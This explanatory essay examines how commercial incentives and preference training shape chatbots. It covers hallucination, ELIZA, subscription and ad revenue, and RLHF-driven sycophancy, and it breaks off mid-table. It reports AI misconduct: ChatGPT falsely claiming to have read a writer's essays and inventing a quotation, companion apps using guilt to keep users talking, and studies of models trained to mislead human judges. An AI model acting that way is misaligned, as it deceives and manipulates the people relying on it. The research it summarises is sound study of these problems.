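# Conversation as a Product: How Commercial Incentives Shape Chatbots and Users' Sense of Whether They Work

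## What is a chatbot, and why can it sound right when it is wrong?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person in ordinary language, usually in text and sometimes by voice. The best-known chatbots today are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to look things up, draft letters, write software or talk about personal problems. The word comes from Chatterbot, a program that Michael Mauldin created in 1994 to converse with the players of a video game, but the first chatbots were built about thirty years earlier. Figueroa-Torres (2025), in *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology*, describes chatbots as objects of research, commercial instruments and partners in intimate conversation, and points out that these roles overlap. A program that began in a laboratory can be both a subscription product and someone's confidant.

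Users can tell within seconds whether a chatbot's reply reads well, but they may need an hour or a specialist's help to find out whether it is true.

### From text predictor to product

A modern chatbot is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce a reply, the software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

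Developers make the model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes this procedure in detail. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text consists only of examples of fluent language, without labels to mark which statements are false. The model still picks up a good deal of knowledge, because it is hard to predict the end of a sentence about photosynthesis without something that functions like knowledge of photosynthesis. But a pretrained model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with four more, as if it were continuing a list of exam questions.

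Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then apply preference training, which adjusts it to produce responses that people choose or rate highly. That can make a model more truthful. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites improvements on several tests but cautions that models of human preference are imperfect proxies for truth.

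A chatbot product includes more than the model. The company adds a chat window and begins every conversation with a hidden text, the system prompt, which can set a name, a manner and a list of things to avoid. It may also add web search, a memory of earlier conversations, or tools that run code. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026), a philosophical study of what chatbot text means, mentions several of these components and notes that when a model works through a problem step by step, the user may see only a summary of the steps. A reply based on a web page the software just fetched can sound much the same as one based only on stored patterns.

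### Sounding right and being right

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra. It might reply, "Good question! Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, when the Duke of York opened its new building." Or it might give the same reply with the year as 1931. The two replies match in *fluency*, which is how easily, coherently and naturally a text reads, whether or not it is true. They also match in *communication style*, which is a reply's tone, warmth, confidence, length and formatting, as distinct from its content. They differ in *accuracy*, the share of a chatbot's checkable statements or answers that are correct.

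A reply of just "1927" would be as accurate as the first reply, but curt instead of chatty. Plenty of people would prefer one of the two for reasons unrelated to Australian history.

The reply containing 1931 is a *hallucination*, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Invented quotations and court cases are notorious examples. The word is a little misleading, since it suggests a malfunction of the senses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, treats hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors. That description seems better, because the same process produces both the right year and the wrong one.

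*Calibration* is agreement between the confidence someone expresses or feels and how often they are right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Users can be poorly calibrated too, for example if they feel sure of ten answers when only six are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a chatbot could get most questions wrong and still be well calibrated if it flagged the doubtful answers as doubtful. Kalai and colleagues reprint two plots of calibration on multiple-choice questions for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. After pretraining, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched its success rate. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Chatbot users don't see these internal probabilities and instead see words like "certainly".

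### Why the wrong answers read as well as the right ones

Models learn spelling and grammar from almost every sentence in their training text. Both follow regular patterns, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow. But many facts follow no pattern, which OpenAI illustrates with a comparison to image recognition. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs using millions of labeled photographs, but if the labels give each pet's birthday instead, no algorithm can learn to predict the date from the picture. Similarly, a model can learn a person's birthday only from text that states it. Einstein's appears often in the training text, and large models seldom get it wrong. A private person's may appear only once, in an obituary, so models are more likely to get it wrong.

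When a model lacks a fact, it can still complete the sentence grammatically. The words "was born on" call for a date, so the model supplies one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in 2025, to give Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if known. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were in the requested format, but they were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three popular chatbots gave three different titles that were plausible for a computer scientist but incorrect.

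The paper also puts the argument in mathematical form. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then use the model as a judge: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Test this judge on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half of it errors picked at random, and call its rate of mistakes err_iiv (for "is it valid?"). The rate at which the model itself generates errors, err, then obeys

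err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining pushes towards zero. The middle term is small for facts like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When both terms are small, a model whose probabilities cannot separate true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones. As a rule of thumb for facts without any pattern, the error rate should be at least about as large as the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text, because that share estimates how much is missing from the text altogether. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

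This holds for models straight out of pretraining. It does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, which can search the web or decline to answer. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The two models got nearly the same number of questions right, but the newer one made about a third as many false statements, which is a large improvement. Still, when the newer model did answer a question, it was wrong more than half the time, and readers could not have identified the wrong answers by their grammar.

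Besides getting rare facts wrong, chatbots make errors that are hard to predict from human experience. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though a child who can spell would know there is one. The model processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K and has no direct access to the letters. A sister model that writes out its reasoning spells the word first and counts correctly. Each new token also depends on the earlier ones, so the text after a wrong token tends to fit the error, which the 2025 survey calls a snowball effect. A false answer can therefore come with false supporting details that are consistent with it.

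Fluency used to be more informative. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it, regularly produced ungrammatical sentences, which were a fair warning about the system. A garbled reply is still a reason for suspicion. But nearly every answer from a current model is fluent, whether true or false, so fluency is little help in deciding which answers to believe.

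### ELIZA

People attributed understanding to conversational programs long before this technology existed. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that ran on a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and answered typed remarks in the manner of a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template, and combined the parts with a stock phrase. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a template that looks for "you" followed later by "me". ELIZA dropped the opening, kept the words between "you" and "me", and returned "What makes you think I hate you?" It would have handled any other verb the same way. If it found no keyword, it replied "Please go on" or brought up something the user had typed earlier. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, the program took about 200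 lines of code.

Casting the program as a therapist was shrewd, because patients assume a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats," the patient does not think the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum saw that people themselves supplied the insight and background knowledge they found in the program.

The most famous story about ELIZA concerns Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched the work for a long time and knew that it was a machine. Weizenbaum (1967) writes in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In a 1976 book, he recalled being startled at how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program (quoted in McCarty, 2023, *Weizenbaum's secretary*). According to IEEE Spectrum, the sense of intimacy persisted even after an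 explanation of how the program worked. Stone and Stojnić use Douglas Hofstadter's term, the *ELIZA effect*, for people's general tendency to credit a conversational system with much more complicated processes and abilities than it has.

This evidence is thin because it consists mostly of one man's recollections, with no count of how many users reacted this way. Weizenbaum also told people to play the part of a patient, and reported that the replies quickly got worse when they stopped. The secretary's request for privacy may also be weaker evidence than its fame suggests, since people want privacy when they write in a diary too.

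Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum never meant ELIZA to be a chatbot. He meant it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines, including the interpretation and misinterpretation involved. Weizenbaum wrote that a main aim of the therapist program was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing its misunderstandings, and he wanted later versions to reveal them. He thought the crucial test of understanding was the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told, not the ability to keep talking.

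### What has changed since

By that test, today's chatbots differ in kind from ELIZA, which held almost no information about the world and discarded nearly everything users typed. Current systems have extensive knowledge, write working software and solve hard problems in mathematics and science. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, by a group of scientists under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found the greatest progress in these fields, but also found that systems that excel at complex work can fail at counting objects. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that hallucinations have become less common. It is often reasonable to trust a chatbot's answer, but hard to know when.

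Stone and Stojnić discuss two conversations from 2025 that show how hard it can be to tell when a chatbot is wrong. The journalist Ezra Klein needed a camp for his children on two odd days and gave the details to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. It listed almost a dozen real options, and Klein enrolled the children in one. A couple of months earlier, the writer Amanda Guinzburg had sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help choose some for a literary agent. ChatGPT called the first one "stunning". When she later questioned whether it was actually reading the essays, it replied that it had read every word, and quoted a line about Instagram that she had never written. It had not retrieved the texts. It then apologized, but misstated which essays it had been able to open. Stone and Stojnić point out that the dialogue was nevertheless coherent throughout, with replies that answered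 the questions, drew contrasts and gave reasons.

These two anecdotes involve two versions of a product and don't show how often either outcome occurs. But both users had a way to check the answers. Klein could look up the camps, and Guinzburg, who had written the essays, was as well placed as anyone to catch an invented quotation. A reader asking about a stranger's essays would have received the same assured replies, with much less to check them against. Most conversations with a chatbot are harder to check than either of these, yet people still come away with a firm opinion that it works or that it is broken. What do they base that opinion on?

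## Why does it pay companies to sell good conversation?

Every reply costs a chatbot's maker money, which it earns back from its customers. Subscribers pay for a month of access, advertisers for clicks, businesses for the amount of text processed, and some people for an artificial companion to talk to. None of them pays directly for accuracy, and each kind of payment gives the company a different reason to care whether its answers are right.

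### What the customers pay for

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business customers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). About eleven in twelve users therefore pay nothing.

Those who do subscribe pay a flat fee. The cheapest plan, ChatGPT Go, cost $8 a month when it reached the United States in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The value of a subscriber depends mostly on how long she stays. The average revenue from a subscriber over her whole stay is the monthly price divided by the share of subscribers who cancel each month. If, for illustration, 5% cancel each month, the average Go subscriber stays 20 months and pays $160. If 4% cancel, she stays 25 months and pays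 $200. Each reply uses computing power, so long conversations raise the company's expenses without raising the fee. The ideal subscriber might ask a few questions a week and never cancel. Under a flat fee, the company benefits from more time spent chatting only if heavy users are less likely to leave.

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed an account by unnamed insiders that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. According to the same account, OpenAI had also missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and subscriber cancellations remained a problem. People cancel when they no longer think a product is worth the fee, and an error they never discover gives them no reason to cancel.

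In December 2025, OpenAI put its ad plans on hold for a "code red" push to improve ChatGPT, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*. Two months later, it began showing ads to American adults on the free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the software chooses an ad based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past responses to ads, then shows it labeled and separate from the answer. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for grocery delivery. Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

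In May, OpenAI began letting advertisers bid by the click. By the end of August, most campaigns used either click bidding or bidding optimized for outcomes such as sales, and the ads ran in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In the latest figures, annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualized figure projects a recent period's revenue over twelve months, so a shopping holiday inflates it. Even $3 billion is only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that some agencies were not seeing results from the ads.

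A social media feed makes more money the longer people scroll, while ads in a chatbot depend more on what people disclose. In its pitch to advertisers, OpenAI points out that users explain their goals, priorities and constraints. A search engine may get three keywords from the same person. The advertising business therefore benefits when people confide in a chatbot, and it is paid for a click whether or not the answer above the ad is correct.

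OpenAI has published principles that should limit the damage. Under these principles, ads do not influence answers, the company keeps ads away from topics like health and politics, and "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." These are real constraints if OpenAI keeps to them, but the last covers only time. A company could honor it and still tune its product for daily visits or for the number of conversations. OpenAI also reported in March 2026 that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned that ads could erode trust, as Search Engine Land recalled. It is less reassuring about accuracy, since people can trust a chatbot that is often wrong.

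Businesses, which pay either for each employee who has access or for the amount of text the model reads and writes, have become larger customers than consumers. At the start of 2026 consumers brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue, but in August its finance chief told shareholders that most now came from businesses, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Anthropic depends even more on business customers. The prospectus it filed to sell shares shows $13.06 billion in usage-based revenue for the first half of 2026, against $3.22 billion from subscriptions, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Companies hold some of those subscriptions, so individuals account for less than a fifth of the total.

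Charging by the amount of text could reward companies for padding. Many business customers keep this in check because they know what a finished job looks like and can move to a competitor. Most individuals asking a factual question are less able to do so.

### Why factual answers are hard to shop for

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search goods, which the buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, which she can judge only by using them. A chair is mostly a search good, and a tin of soup is an experience good. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot fully check even after using it. Car repair is a standard example, because the driver can tell that the car runs again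 but not whether it needed the new part she paid for.

A chatbot combines all three kinds of good. Anyone can try its communication style on a free plan for ten minutes before paying. A recipe it provides is an experience good, since the user can judge it by eating the result. But someone who asks why the Hanseatic League declined will probably never learn whether the reply was right, and someone who asks whether a lease clause is enforceable may find out only if the landlord sues. Even a good outcome does not prove that the advice was right, because a patient who follows a chatbot's suggestion and recovers cannot tell whether the suggestion helped or the illness passed by itself.

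People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so to check a reply they need a source that could have answered the question in the first place. If they look one up every time, the chatbot saves them no work. Some answers can be checked without a source because they are hard to find but easy to recognize, like the title of a half-remembered film. Links to web pages also make checking easier if the user opens them and the pages support the claim, but it still takes some work.

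Darby and Karni were concerned with fraud. A dishonest mechanic knows that the old part was fine and profits from the driver's ignorance. A chatbot company usually doesn't know whether a particular answer is right. But the market can reward accuracy too little even when the company deceives no one, because buyers have trouble rewarding a seller for providing more of a quality they cannot see.

In a hypothetical example, two models each give 100 answers. Model A gets 90 right and model B gets 95, so B makes half as many errors. If users notice one error in five, they see 2 errors from A and 1 from B. The true gap is 5 errors per 100 answers, but users see a gap of only 1.

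| Share of errors that users notice | Errors seen from A | Errors seen from B | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Communication style, meanwhile, is visible in all 100 answers. If A's replies are slightly more pleasant, a user will prefer B only if the one additional error she notices in A's answers matters more to her than the more pleasant style of all 100. It may well matter more if the error was an invented court case in a legal brief.

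The averages also overstate how well an individual user can tell which model is more accurate. Suppose she carefully compares the two models over 100 questions each and has a one-in-five chance of noticing each error, independently of the others. There is a 38% chance that she will notice at least as many errors from B as from A, and so find no sign that B is more accurate.

A company can do much better than this. With millions of conversations, it can detect even a small difference in complaints, and its staff can check answers against reliable sources to measure the whole gap. So the maker of model B may know that it has the better product, but it has trouble getting paid for the four-fifths of the improvement that customers don't notice. It can tell them about it, but a claim about accuracy is hard for customers to check.

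The example also assumes that users notice serious and trivial errors at the same rate, which they probably don't. A company doesn't have to trade accuracy for charm, since one model can have both. The example is about where the next month of engineering work earns the most, and on these numbers, style has an advantage unrelated to how much it matters to the user's interests.

### Conversation by design

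A language model could present information as an encyclopedia or a search engine does, without using "I" or expressing pleasure at helping. Chatbot makers chose to present it as a dialogue with a speaker, and they have since strengthened the impression that someone is speaking.

The first-person voice is the oldest of these features, dating back at least to ELIZA. It is convenient because people already know how to hold a conversation and need no manual. It also makes a string of likely words read like a first-hand account. "I checked, and the deadline is Friday" sounds as if someone looked up the date, but whether the software checked anything depends on tools the user may not see.

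Speech strengthens the effect. In September 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices, with names such as Juniper and Breeze. Speech can make chatbots usable for people who cannot easily read or type. But a spoken answer is harder to check than the same words on a screen, because a listener cannot glance back at a figure or follow a link while the voice continues.

A chatbot's memory saves users from repeating that they are vegetarian or that their daughter is called Ana. It also discourages them from switching to a competitor's chatbot, where they would have to give these details again, even if that chatbot is more accurate. When users pay by subscription, the company earns another fee for each month they stay.

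Chatbots may also end an answer with a follow-up offer, such as turning it into a checklist. Sometimes the user needs the checklist, but the offer also invites another message. An outsider cannot tell from the text alone whether the company kept the offer because users got more done or because they stayed. Weizenbaum also wanted his therapist program to keep the conversation going, but he had no revenue that depended on it.

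The most explicit features are personality settings. With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI offered preset styles that included Friendly, Candid and Quirky, and it soon added controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. Users have no comparable control for accuracy. The closest option is to let a model reason for longer before it answers, which often makes it more accurate and costs the company more to run.

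Companion apps, which fill the intimate role that Figueroa-Torres describes, go furthest because the relationship is the product. Replika, released in 2017, gives each user a single artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI lets people talk to thousands of characters that other users wrote. Little of what a companion says can be accurate or inaccurate. For example, no fact could make its description of its day wrong. Users can judge whether they enjoy talking to a companion, but its effect on their lives over several years is another credence good.

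De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of the farewells, the app replied with a tactic such as guilt, a plea not to be left alone or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments with American adults, these replies increased conversation after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger and did not enjoy themselves more. The more coercive messages also made them more likely to say they would quit the app, so a company that counted only messages would mistake irritation for success. One of the six apps, built for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, which suggests that companies can run such apps without them.

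### What the launch announcements promise

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022 as a model that "interacts in a conversational way." The company wrote that the dialogue format let the model answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises. All three are claims about conversation, though admitting mistakes and challenging false premises also bear on truth. The first limitation listed on the same page was that ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible but incorrect answers.

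OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o in May 2024 focused on spoken conversation. The model could respond to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, which OpenAI compared to human response times, and in demonstrations it laughed, sang and reacted to a speaker's mood. On English text and code, OpenAI said only that it matched GPT-4 Turbo. It was also cheaper for developers and better at handling images and other languages, but it made headlines for how natural it felt to speak to.

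OpenAI pitched GPT-5 differently in August 2025, with a specific claim about correctness. It said that with web search on, the model's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. It also presented GPT-5 as less effusively agreeable. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu at the same time, but many paying users protested, and it restored the model for them within days.

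Three months later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 under the title *A smarter, more conversational ChatGPT*. It described the everyday version as warmer by default and said users wanted AI to be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. It also reported gains in following instructions and on tests of mathematics and programming. The announcement presented warmth alongside competence, giving it more prominence than the GPT-5 launch had. The change may mean that OpenAI had found accuracy insufficient as a selling point, or that it thought GPT-5 had taken care of accuracy and the chatbot's manner still needed fixing.

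Anthropic has also advertised correctness, saying when it released Claude 2.1 in November 2023 that the model made half as many false statements as the previous version. These announcements are a few prominent examples, mostly from one company, and a count of every advertisement might show a different balance between conversation and correctness.

A third kind of claim, about completed work, is prominent in late 2026. OpenAI is promoting Dots, an agent that keeps running and acts for its user. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus on a product that goes beyond suggesting code to "planning, writing, testing, and debugging." The 40% in the title is a claim about price per task. It is useful to customers who can tell when a task is done properly, but other customers still lack the most important information, which is whether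 the work was done properly.

Even so, companies still use conversation as a selling point. Anthropic began merging its office agent with its ordinary chat application in September 2026, so that users can go from a simple question to a long piece of work in the same exchange. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, Altman conceded that the models were very smart but that the company had much to do to make them more usable and easier to work with, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. His remark could refer to the models' tone or to their failure to do what people ask. The early testers who disliked GPT-6.2 had at least the second problem, and one found it almost unusable for really complex tasks.

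### Customers who can test the work

The strongest pressure in the other direction comes from programmers, because a charming explanation does not make up for a program that crashes. Programmers routinely run automatic tests that compare what a program does with what it should do, and a coding agent can run the same tests before it hands over its work. This makes much of coding an experience good that customers can judge within minutes.

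There is a lot of money in selling good conversation. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times what it was a year earlier. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to the end of September. Employers paid an average of less than $75 a month for each employee on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who did not use its coding agent, Claude Code. 华尔街见闻 reports that the top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, which could mean up to $1,500 a month.

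Some of this difference in spending surely reflects the value of work that customers can verify, but the comparison is between the heaviest users of one product and the average users of others. Coding agents also process far more text than chatbots do, since they read whole projects and try again when a test fails. Customers who pay by the amount of text processed would spend more on coding agents even if both kinds of work were equally easy to check.

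OpenAI's recent troubles are better evidence that such customers can punish a model they dislike. By the end of November, its revenue had been flat for two months at about $50 billion a year, roughly 20% below its own expectations, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Forlini writes that people familiar with the figures partly blamed the reception of GPT-6.2. One tester who had "genuinely hated" aspects of the model recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. 虎嗅网 reports that the new models received 5.9% of spending by developers who connect their own software to a model, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Stronger competition from Google and others makes it hard to say how much of the shortfall came from the model itself.

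Tests cover only what their writers thought of, so a program can pass every one and still have a security hole. Much business use also resembles consumer use. There is no test for a market summary or a memo on a competitor, and the manager who approved the contract may judge it by how it reads. Rijo reports that the hazards Anthropic's prospectus describes to investors include wrong answers delivered with confidence.

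Consumer chat also matters to companies that earn little from it directly. Anthropic books the computing cost of free access as sales and marketing because, according to its prospectus, developers and other professionals start using Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it. Many of these users are programmers with a professional interest in whether Claude works, so free access may encourage accuracy more than most marketing does. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic organizes its research priorities and product plans around business use.

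Courts and investors can punish errors that ordinary customers would miss. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was traveling after a death in the family, that he could claim a reduced fare after the flight. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt several hundred dollars. The same principle applies to every company that uses a chatbot to deal with customers. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard, which later became Gemini, contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, though worries about competition from Microsoft probably contributed to the fall.

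Both mistakes became known because Moffatt asked for his refund and astronomers saw the advertisement. Liability and reputation give a company a strong reason to avoid errors that become public, but a weaker one to avoid a wrong date in an answer that one person reads at home.

OpenAI reportedly wants its staff to put short-term revenue ahead of a larger audience (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). If that means more business contracts, customers who test the chatbot's work will have more influence over the product. If it means more ads and fewer canceled subscriptions, the company will have more reason to favor whatever keeps people talking. In either case, people on free plans have no purchasing department to run trials for them, and a company can most easily judge whether it served them well by how they reacted to what they read.

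## How does training on people's preferences reward style over accuracy?

Companies count people's reactions and also use them to train chatbots. Preference training turns the reactions into a score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

First, a paid rater or an ordinary user sees a prompt with two possible responses and picks the one they think is better. Next, the developer uses those choices to train a separate model, called a *reward model*, that gives any response a numerical score. This model replaces the raters during training because they are too slow and expensive to judge every response. Finally, the chatbot writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely.

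Raters don't have to explain their choices. This is much of the method's appeal, since most people can recognize a good condolence letter, though few could write down the rules for one. But a rater who picks an answer because she knows it is correct contributes the same data as one who picks it because it sounds confident.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

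P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A response's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores. Responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance, a response with a one-point lead has a 73% chance, and one with a two-point lead has an 88% chance. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

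Suppose raters compare two answers to the question of when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra. One confidently gives the wrong year, 1931. The other says it was probably 1927 but that the date is worth checking. If 30% of raters catch the error and choose the hedged answer, while the other 70% prefer the confident one, the formula gives the wrong answer a score ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher, even though none of the raters wanted a false date. If 60% had caught the error and chosen the hedged answer, the wrong answer would have scored about 0.41 lower, and training would have discouraged it.

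The third step can enlarge this difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the usual version of this step, in which the chatbot gains from a higher score but pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Under ideal conditions, the result is

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(β · r(a))

where β measures how hard the developer pushes for a high score. If the chatbot gives the two Canberra answers equally often before training, the formula leads to these results:

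| Strength of training (β) | How often the chatbot gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 99% |

At a strength of 1, the chatbot reproduces the split among the raters. At higher strengths, it gives the majority's choice more often than the majority chose it. The result also depends on how often the model gave each answer before training. If it gave the wrong year 1% of the time before training, it would do so 11% of the time at a strength of 3. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that training has almost nothing to amplify when a model already gives the right answer almost every time.

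### What raters miss

The 30% in this example is made up, but raters do overlook errors, and they overlook more when the tone is confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers score 900 texts for overall quality. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A separate group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

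In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either with authority or as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. The three researchers labeled a sample of the results themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in the assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without any instruction about tone. By the researchers' count, the cautious texts contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

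Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68, but raters may not be rewarding an assertive tone for its own sake, since a writer who knows the answer has less reason to hedge. The researchers also expected to find the bias they were checking for, and they admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Neither concern easily explains the result for cautious texts, where the crowdworkers' error estimates moved in the opposite direction from the researchers'.

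The raters also failed to judge each quality separately. In the first experiment, some texts answered a different prompt from the one on the screen. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although their instructions were to judge factual claims independently of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion first and then find errors to match it. If so, raters check facts less strictly when a reply makes a good first impression.

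### What raters like

People also favor answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in data Anthropic had used for preference training. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. Then they fitted a statistical model to predict the human rater's choice from these labels. The model predicted correctly for 71.3% of the pairs it had not seen, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

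Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors that people would prefer a response, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so agreement was one of many features that improved its chances slightly.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a harder test using 266 popular misconceptions. To get a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake, they generated 4,096 responses for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 chatbot, scored this sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, but the sycophantic answer still beat it 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.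 Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The difference between the two kinds of correction is encouraging, because it means that raters can prefer a true answer if it is written well. The test also deliberately favored false answers by using the most persuasive of thousands of drafts, which ordinary chatbots do not do. But it still shows the problem with asking non-experts to judge hard questions, and adding more non-experts would not fix it.

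Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The mistakes about poems became less common when Sharma and colleagues instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from a related model. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training cannot be its only source.

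### Approval without correctness

If raters miss errors, training could make a chatbot better at getting approval without making it better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Then 35 people recruited online and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the models' work from before and after preference training. The judges had three minutes to check an answer against the story and ten minutes to check a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

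After training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the work, while the share that was actually correct hardly changed. Their mistakes also increased:

| Task and reward | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
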